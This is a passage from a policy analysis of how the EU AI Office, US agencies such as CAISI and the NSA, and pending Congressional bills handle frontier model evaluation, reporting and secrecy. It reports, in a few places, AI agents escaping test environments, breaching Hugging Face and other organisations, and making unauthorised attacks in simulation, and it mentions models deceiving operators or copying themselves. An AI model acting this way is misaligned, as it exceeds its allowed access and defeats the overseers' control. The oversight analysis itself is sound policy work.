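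The other entries could stay empty because Article 93 does not require a retest, a review date or an official's acceptance of the residual risk. The Commission could declare the matter finished in January, before the filter existed, while American accident investigators would still consider such a case open.

Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings that could have led to a fine if requested measures prove ineffective or the developer breaks a binding commitment. The regulation does not expressly mention a commitment that the developer keeps but that does not work. The Commission could probably reopen proceedings in that case too, because the list of grounds is not exhaustive and includes a significant change in the risk from the model. However, someone must first discover the failure, and neither regulation makes anyone responsible for doing so.

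It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a developer just for breaking a commitment. The text of Article 101 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but mentions commitments only as a factor in setting the amount. A developer might argue that it volunteered the measure and the Commission never requested it. The Commission could still try to fine the developer for breaking another part of the Act.

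The Commission could avoid much of this trouble by making the retest part of the commitment. In the example, the developer could promise to give the AI Office access to the filtered model by 1 March, and the Commission could wait for the results before declaring the matter finished.

### Who checks the evaluation

Neither Article 92 nor the 2026 regulation sets a standard for the AI Office's tests or requires a statement on whether they were adequate. The panel can advise on evaluation methods, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. But the law does not require either of them to judge whether a particular evaluation met criteria such as strong elicitation and repeatable results.

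A developer facing a fine can provide some of the missing scrutiny. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus supporting evidence. Outside technical experts hired by the developer can see most of the Commission's file, but not the panel's internal documents. They would have a strong incentive to look for badly scored tasks or too few attempts.

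This only helps when the evaluators report a problem. If they find nothing because they put too little effort into elicitation, the developer has no reason to complain, so a reassuring result is the least likely to be challenged.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, soon after several serious incidents. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests.

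By early December the Commission had not announced a qualified alert, an Article 92 evaluation or an Article 93 measure. Its known enforcement steps against developers of general-purpose models were requests for information.

The first requests went out in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, gives a more plausible date of 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

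On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss of control over AI models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office had followed the panel's advice when it sent questions to Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the panel can influence enforcement without a formal alert.

The dates of the later requests are also uncertain. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 November that the office had sent both companies specific questions the previous Friday about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the Commission made its request in October. There may have been two rounds, since KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI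 et Anthropic après les piratages* mentions two requests to each company, with replies on 24 November.

Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. This reply makes a secret evaluation of either company's models unlikely, but an unpublished alert is still possible because the Commission can respond to an alert by requesting information.

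The companies may contest the Commission's authority over these incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, and some think it does not cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico quoted a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office might have to wait for an escape or a release before acting on a warning about an unreleased model.

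Staffing may also limit the number of evaluations. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has hired outside specialists, including the evaluator METR, to help it spot signs that models could evade human control.

### Legal consequences and candour

The main advantage of a legal procedure is that it requires officials to respond. The AI Office has to decide what to do about every complete alert, while American officials can ignore the US centre's results.

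But experts and companies may write more cautiously when their words can lead to a fine. A panel member who believes a model can take over a company network might settle for "may pose risks in certain conditions" to win the 31st vote. A company's lawyers may rewrite an engineer's frank account of a failure before it reaches the AI Office. Other developers may notice that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and may now face formal proceedings.

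Companies also take a risk by keeping quiet, because the Act requires them to report serious incidents and allows fines for misleading answers. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received a report about another incident, according to The Standard. Virkkunen said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. That could be a sign of guarded reporting, though her own explanation was that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

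The panel could preserve its experts' plain language by attaching the testers' original report to each alert. Article 90 allows the panel to include any information it considers relevant. Members could then vote on whether to send the alert without agreeing on every sentence of the evidence.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a separate whistleblower tool that lets company employees and contractors send the AI Office information anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The office's ordinary complaints tool requires people to identify themselves and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

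## Classified testing and the halt to public reports in the United States

In June 2026 the United States set up a testing process for AI models and classified the most important part of it. The process has no equivalent of the European rule that an official must respond to an expert warning within two weeks. The same month, White House officials reportedly told the government's civilian testing centre to stop publishing its results.

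### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting CISA and two White House advisers, but it isn't quite clear what that decision covers. The White House text mentions both the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers, then gives "such a determination" to the director. The phrase most naturally refers to the threshold, but Senator Ted Budd took it to include the sharing as well.

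A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners may get the model well before the public does. This process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence or permit.

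Thirty days could be enough for a repair. In the specimen record for the email assistant, the evaluator retested the filter 11 days after deciding that a mitigation was necessary. But the order does not require the testers to recommend a mitigation, repeat a test or say whether their methods were adequate. It also does not require a periodic report. The two advisers should hear about each decision because the director must consult them, but nobody has to tell the president or Congress that a model has crossed the threshold.

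For ordinary software, the order sets up a clearinghouse in which the government and companies look for vulnerabilities, confirm them, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. There is no equivalent for flaws in the AI models.

### A threshold and a margin of error

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) points out that a secret threshold can lead to two kinds of mistake. The NSA might designate a model that is not dangerous enough, which would delay its developer and waste the government's time, or fail to designate one that is. Developers cannot see the tests or check that the NSA treats rival companies alike, so some may not take part.

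The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. The centres would give one of three verdicts on each standard: "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold". They would send the sponsoring agency a classified report with their methods, results and limitations. The Federation suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year.

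In July 2026 CAISI published scores on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The table applies an invented threshold of 40 to four of those scores. The real threshold is classified and may not be a single number.

| Model | Score (standard error) | 95 per cent range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 (1.1) | 55.0 to 59.4 | Exceeds threshold |
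| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 (1.1) | 38.5 to 42.9 | Undetermined |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 (1.1) | 35.9 to 40.3 | Undetermined |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 (0.9) | 19.6 to 23.2 | Does not exceed threshold |

If the testers could only answer yes or no, GPT-5.5 would be covered and Opus 4.8 would not. The gap between them is 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The government would ask OpenAI for early access to GPT-5.5, but not Anthropic for early access to Opus 4.8, because of a difference that could easily be chance.

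### Test methods under NSPM-11

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that rescinded NSM-25 and required test methods by 3 October, mostly for AI the government itself uses. The methods must cover "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems". The White House does not define either term. Conformity verification normally means checking a product against a standard, and sustainment means keeping it in working order after it enters service. If the methods required a new test after every update, they would add a step missing from most public accounts of AI repairs.

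Tests of reliability and controllability would not measure a model's danger to the public. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. A model could do well on both and still be very good at helping an attacker break into a hospital's network.

The methods go to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who review them before publication "where appropriate", so they may never be published. The memorandum also called for a policy by 3 September on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, with "reporting requirements" that it does not describe. Its classified annex, due the same day, may contain other reporting requirements.

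In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum separately. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, explains that Biden had frontier models tested through a civilian standards body, while Trump has moved testing inside the security agencies and made assurance a condition of contracts. He thinks this could work if the agencies build ways to verify their standards, including independent evaluation, and if Congress writes the arrangement into law. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out the memorandum.

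### The instruction to stop publishing

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from 9 June carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order. The centre was still testing models internally. In May, officials had also told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

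This account comes entirely from unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The same sources described a dispute over responsibilities, with some officials complaining that the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. National security, the stated concern, may therefore not have been the only motive.

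Some public reports still appeared during the halt. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. CAISI finished its assessment of the model on 8 July, and NIST put the full 21-page report online on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). That month, CAISI and UK AISI also reported on Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network. Scale AI later published DualChem, the chemistry test it had developed with CAISI.

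The GLM-5.2 assessment covers safeguards in more detail than the centre's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro did. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building an attack for no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. It was harder to hijack than other Chinese models, and none of the 31 public attacks the centre tried succeeded. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older.

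Both of the centre's own July publications were about Chinese models, which Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate publicly. The instruction to halt public reports may have exempted these publications, or the White House may have approved each one. But the GLM-5.2 report also included hacking scores for three leading American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the filters around them switched off. The government published these scores six weeks after an order had made the measurement of such capabilities classified.

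Publication seems to have stopped after July. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". In late November the news section of its page at NIST still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment. The page is not a full record, since it did not show the Kimi K3 findings.

The reports also differ on what stopped: the Journal wrote about assessments of models, whereas the Associated Press wrote about research in general. In early June the centre's page at NIST also listed papers on the statistics of AI tests and on monitoring systems after release. There is much less reason to withhold these papers, because they reveal nothing about any particular model and an evaluator could use them to judge its own methods.

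### Questions from Congress and an unpublished framework

Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the NSA's involvement and called its expertise "world-class". He asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and to allow publication of the centre's research "to the extent possible", which leaves the White House to decide how much can be published. His main reason was that other researchers and companies build on what the centre publishes.

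Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. The AP did not name the members who asked or report an answer. By then, the explanation given by the Journal's sources had become less convincing. They had said the pause would last only while officials set up the new process, but the order's 60 days ended on 1 August, and the administration had finished the voluntary testing framework by about that date.

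The framework stayed secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that outsiders could not tell which standards the government wanted companies to meet. Neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place, so if a developer says nothing, its model may have passed, failed or never gone to the government. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

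OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". UK AISI published its findings on the model's unauthorised attacks in simulation, so a member of Congress could learn more about Astra's behaviour from the British government than from the American one.

### Moving the evaluators closer to the White House

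The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April a former Anthropic researcher took the job and lost it within days. The Journal's sources said the White House had asked him to resign, and some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, an unnamed White House official, blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. CNA, which carried a Reuters summary of the report, could not immediately get a comment from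 the White House or the Commerce Department.

If that is right, Cairncross was already one of the centre's managers when he reportedly told it to stop publishing, so the instruction came from within its chain of command. It would also mean that the same two men help manage the testers, review the government's test methods before publication, and advise the NSA's director on which models are covered. Someone who thought a test was poor would find few senior officials without a stake in it to complain to.

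In a vaguer account, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement or a looser version of it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and instead pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

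Trump had announced the Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This would let test results reach them directly, but the announcement, as quoted in the article, does not mention evaluations. It is about keeping America in the lead and dealing with companies and the public.

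*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported on 15 October that the Force had formally adopted its charter. The Force then told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Incident reports would be useful, but they come from the developers, and only after something has gone wrong.

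The Force's next known step also relied on the companies. On 3 December it met the six that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA's summary of the White House statement does not say whether the government would see the auditors' reports.

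The statement contained one result, repeating the government's assessment that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This matters to the public because cryptography protects bank accounts and private messages. But the assessment would still be true if the threat were immediate for a few systems or a year away for everyone. CNA's summary gives no method or level of confidence, so a reader cannot tell whether the government had ruled out either possibility.

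Congress may soon ask for more information. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents, although the White House could resist handing over classified ones.

### What secrecy and closeness can offer

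A good report on a model's hacking ability is also useful to hackers. If testers write that a model kept failing until they gave it a particular tool, they tell readers which tool to use. The NSA can also test models on unpublished software flaws, which avoids contamination (models having seen the test material in training) as long as the flaws stay secret.

Secrecy can also make people more candid. In a classified report, testers can name a company, describe its weakest safeguard and admit that their own test was rushed, without giving competitors or newspapers information they could use. Developers may share more information if they expect it to stay private. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory reviews of powerful models, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer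 Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The centre's distance from the White House has not brought it much influence, judging by the decision to put export controls on two Anthropic models. Evaluators who worked near the president's advisers might at least have been present when that decision was discussed. Some people told the Associated Press that moving the centre closer to the White House could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's AI Taskforce began with a similar arrangement, in which its chair reported to the Prime Minister.

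### What publication and distance can offer

Outsiders can challenge the centre's public work, as Hartford and others did over DeepSeek, but only the few people with clearance can catch a scoring error in a classified test. Many of them may work for the agency that made the error.

Distance from senior officials protects the wording of an evaluation body's findings. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute results to suit the technology industry. This could happen without an order, because staff who know that their superiors want American AI to dominate may choose milder words or postpone a test that could embarrass an American company. The removal of a director within days of his appointment has probably made staff less willing to take risks.

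An informal reporting line makes it harder to detect whether findings were changed before they reached the president. NSM-25 at least specified publicly who was to write to the president and through whom. If staff brief an adviser in conversation, there may be no dated draft to compare with what the adviser later tells the president, so even a rule against altering reports would have little to apply to.

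The arguments for secrecy are convincing for tasks, prompts and logs, but much weaker for the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, or which companies declined to take part. The GLM-5.2 report showed how well Mythos Preview could attack Chrome's code without explaining how to do it. It also disclosed that the centre had not removed the refusals trained into any model, so readers could see that the scores might understate what a determined attacker would achieve.

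The argument that secrecy encourages candour holds only if the people who read a secret report cannot punish those who wrote it. The nuclear laboratory directors' classified letters at least reach the president and Congress unaltered, whereas the centre's reports would be read by its own managers. Combining secrecy with reporting to managers is therefore riskier than either alone, because the managers have the most reason to soften a finding and few outsiders could notice if they did.

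### A public summary with a classified annex

An evaluator could divide each report into a public text and a classified annex, as the White House did with NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced. For a test of hacking ability, the division might look like this.

| | Public summary | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Model version, type of test, number of attempts, success rate and its range | Tasks, prompts, tools and logs |
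| Action | Whether the testers thought a mitigation necessary, its status and the date of any retest | The flaw itself and any way round the repair |
| Methods | Verdict on adequacy, time spent on elicitation, developers that declined | Unpublished software flaws used in the test, and reviewers' detailed criticisms |

Delaying the public summary would reduce the remaining danger. The testers could send the full report to officials immediately and publish the summary only after a repair had passed its retest, or after a deadline such as 90 days if none had. Without the deadline, a developer could keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair.

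Officials might still move anything awkward into the annex. The summary should say how many findings the annex contains and how many are still open, from which an attacker would learn almost nothing. Some facts may also be harmless alone but revealing together, as the Pentagon argued when it took down its old test reports. That could justify omitting a few details, but not the whole summary.

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead. The public might read only that "the model did not complete the attack", while the annex records that it finished 31 of 32 steps before the testers ran out of money. Someone with clearance who works for neither the evaluator nor the White House should compare the summary with the annex and publicly confirm that the summary is fair. GAO, which has audited secret assessments before, could do this for Congress.

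## Bills that would require reports to Congress

A reporting duty set by law would be harder to cancel than the one in NSM-25. Two pending bills would require regular reports to Congress that draw on AI testing, and a third would rely mainly on reports by developers and private auditors. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* would give the US centre, then called CAISI, its own legislation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced it on 18 June 2026.

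| | Senate bill (Hawley and Blumenthal) | House bill (Obernolte and others) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Energy Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| To whom | Congress | House Science and Senate Commerce committees |
| When | Within 360 days of enactment, then at least once a year | Each year, within 90 days of the president's budget |
| Findings | A summary and analysis of test outcomes | New capabilities that may affect national or economic security, and a comparison with foreign rivals |
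| Mitigation | No requirement to report on fixes | No requirement to report on fixes |
| Methods | No adequacy statement | No adequacy statement |
| Testing | Compulsory for developers | Voluntary |
| Expires after | Seven years | Five years |

The House column is based on the bill's text of 16 June. The House Science Committee adopted a substitute text and several amendments on 25 June, according to the committee's Democrats in *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, so the clauses may have changed.

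### What the clauses require

The Senate bill has the stronger clause on findings. The Energy Secretary would have to analyse test outcomes and identify trends, risks and behaviours, such as a model's ability to copy itself or its attempts to deceive its operators. The Secretary would also have to recommend standards, licensing requirements and oversight that match the risks, giving Congress proposals to accept or reject. But the report could discuss models in general without naming any.

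The bill's definitions could also make the findings hard to interpret. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 110 words when a user asks for 100. A count of such incidents would be of little use unless the department also graded their severity, which the bill does not require.

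The department would have much of the missing information on mitigation and methods. The programme must develop mitigation strategies, give each developer a formal report on risks and safety measures, test with attacks at least as strong as those expected in real life, and arrange independent assessments where feasible. But the Secretary would not have to tell Congress whether the mitigations worked or whether the tests met these standards.

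The report required by the House bill would mostly cover the centre itself, including its budget, goals, consultations and staff shortages. The section on staff comes closest to stating whether the centre's testing is adequate. Congress might learn from it that the centre had too few biologists, but not whether its biology tests could support the conclusions drawn from them.

The centre's director could send assessments and recommendations to the National Security Council without going through the Commerce Secretary. Congress would get only the Secretary's report, and the bill has no rule like the one that protects the nuclear laboratory directors' letters from changes. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to.

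### Claude Mythos Preview under the Senate bill

If the Senate bill had become law on the day its sponsors introduced it, the first report would have been due on 24 September 2026. Claude Mythos Preview would probably have been one of the report's main subjects, assuming that training the model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the bill's threshold for an advanced system.

In UK AISI's tests on the simulated company network, a model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version succeeded in six of ten. If the Energy Department had obtained these results, the Secretary could have met the requirement on findings by writing that the most advanced models could now take over small company networks. Congress might not have learned that there were two versions, that the testers made only ten attempts with each, or that the network had no active defenders.

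The Secretary would also have had to recommend standards or licensing rules that dealt with this ability. But the Secretary would not have had to state in the report whether Anthropic's decision to limit access to selected partners was enough, or name anyone who had accepted the remaining risk.

By September the first result would have been about five months old, and the bill does not require an earlier warning to Congress. A developer could also still release a model that did badly, because the bill bans release only if the developer has not taken part in the programme or supplied the materials the department requested.

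Under the House bill, the Mythos result would belong in the report's section on new capabilities, and again the report would not have to name the model. The first report could not have covered the result in time either. The deadline for the fiscal 2027 report has already passed, because it was counted from the president's budget, submitted by May 2026. If Congress passed the bill now, the first practical deadline would follow the 2028 budget, which is normally due in February 2027.

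### Audits under the Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish their safety plans and follow them. With each new model, they would also publish their risk assessments and the steps they had taken to mitigate those risks. They would report serious safety incidents to the centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incidents threatened lives.

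Each of these developers would also have to hire a private auditor licensed by the centre to check whether the developer was following its plan and whether the plan was adequate. These audits would cover mitigation and methods better than either of the other bills, but the reports would go to the centre and to any state attorney general who asked for them. The summary mentions two GAO reports, on regulations that hold back AI and on the security of model weights and open-source software. It mentions no regular report to Congress on test results, although a short summary could leave one out.

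Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework so far but finds a gap in enforcement. The centre could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but the developer might not have to act if the auditor found its mitigations inadequate. Bullock also doubts that Commerce Secretary Lutnick would make the system a priority. Trahan's office has indicated it may be willing to fix the enforcement gap.

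Auditors who depend on developers for work have a reason to be lenient with them. Bullock expects this to cause a race to the bottom under an Illinois law that lets developers choose and pay their auditors. The federal draft would let the centre set rules on conflicts of interest, but each developer would still hire its own auditor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits, instead of letting developers choose their own. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund it. The Federation prefers private auditors under public oversight because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

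Neutral assignment would remove much of an auditor's incentive to please the company. But an opt-in fee gives developers another form of influence, since those that disliked their audits could stop paying. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it could face the same political pressure that worries the Federation. The proposal overstates the problem in saying that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or the assessors they choose, because the US centre and UK AISI have also tested models.

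### What it would cost

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's actual budget at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. IFP estimates that a "limited" centre needs $26 million a year and an "equipped" one needs $84 million to carry out all its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan.

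The $84 million budget would provide $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the tests, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing AI experts into government. The other $32 million would cover computing, contractors, overheads, managers and support staff.

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000. It adds 10 per cent for overheads, then 18 per cent of the new total for contractors and computing, for a total of about $454,000 per employee. At that rate, $84 million would support about 185 people, $26 million about 57, and $10 million about 22. IFP spoke to members of AI evaluation organisations, who may favour generous budgets, but it also compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies.

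An annual report is a much bigger burden for a small centre than for a large one. If four people spent three months writing it, that would take about 4.5 per cent of the year's working time for a staff of 22, but only about 0.5 per cent for a staff of 185.

A shortage of staff would probably damage the reports more than a shortage of computing power. UK AISI's hardest simulated network cost little to run but took five months to build. IFP points out that evaluators also need time for elicitation and for checking hundreds of pages of a model's output. A small centre might have to do less of both.

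The report might omit some subjects. IFP thinks a limited centre could run its core tests on new models but would have to skip many secondary tasks. Neither bill would require the report to list the tests the centre had not run. IFP writes that policymakers already get few briefings because there are too few experts, and that these briefings tend to be "high-level and sanitized".

The House bill would authorise $20 million a year, less than both IFP's estimate for a limited centre and the $27 million the president requested for 2027. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure, according to Roll Call (2026).

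The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the centre charge fees to auditors and large developers. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, calls this an order of magnitude more than the centre's "current $15M appropriation". The increase is actually to a little under seven times that amount, and the $15 million seems to include the loan. The Senate bill provides no new money, so the Energy Department would have to pay for the programme from its existing budget or ask Congress for more.

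### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Some people object to compulsory testing itself. The Senate bill would demand information and fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that this amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would lead to active regulation. The White House has also been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal argue in the Senate bill's statement of purpose that Congress needs results from actual tests before it decides how to regulate.

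When testing is voluntary, a developer may stop offering its models if bad results go to Congress. The House bill tries to prevent this by giving the centre no regulatory powers and barring governments from regulating developers on the basis of information the developers provide. Under the bill, nobody may publish a developer's information without its consent, which could weaken the reports. A company might claim that this rule covers results from a model it supplied, although the bill separately lets the director publish evaluations. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that the centre's own results are not the developer's information.

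Leaks are a more serious risk under the Senate bill because the Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. The bill calls for classified testing but has no specific rules for protecting these materials. It also does not specify whether the report to Congress should be public, classified or split into a public summary and a classified annex.

Several departments could also test the same model. The House bill would require the centre's director to avoid unnecessarily duplicating NIST's other AI work, and the Great American AI Act has a similar rule for its programme of shared test facilities. Neither rule would stop the Energy and Commerce departments from sending Congress separate reports on the same model, and someone would then have to explain any conflict between the results.

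Members of Congress might not read the reports. They may be more likely to read the one required by the House bill, because it would arrive while Congress was considering the centre's next budget. More members may also be interested now. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures and help write legislation, according to Lau and colleagues.

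### Prospects in the new Congress

The House bill has made the most progress. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0, but it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. The Senate bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

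In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the auditing part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), but by then he and Trahan no longer agreed on the text.

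They disagree mainly over state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the July bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

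Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump can veto their bills. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

Supporters could also try to add a reporting duty to the annual defence bill, which a president may be more reluctant to veto. The AI law that the House bill would amend passed as part of the defence act for fiscal 2021. Congress had not finished the 2027 defence bill by 1 December, but the main AI proposals lawmakers were trying to attach to it concerned computer chip exports to China.
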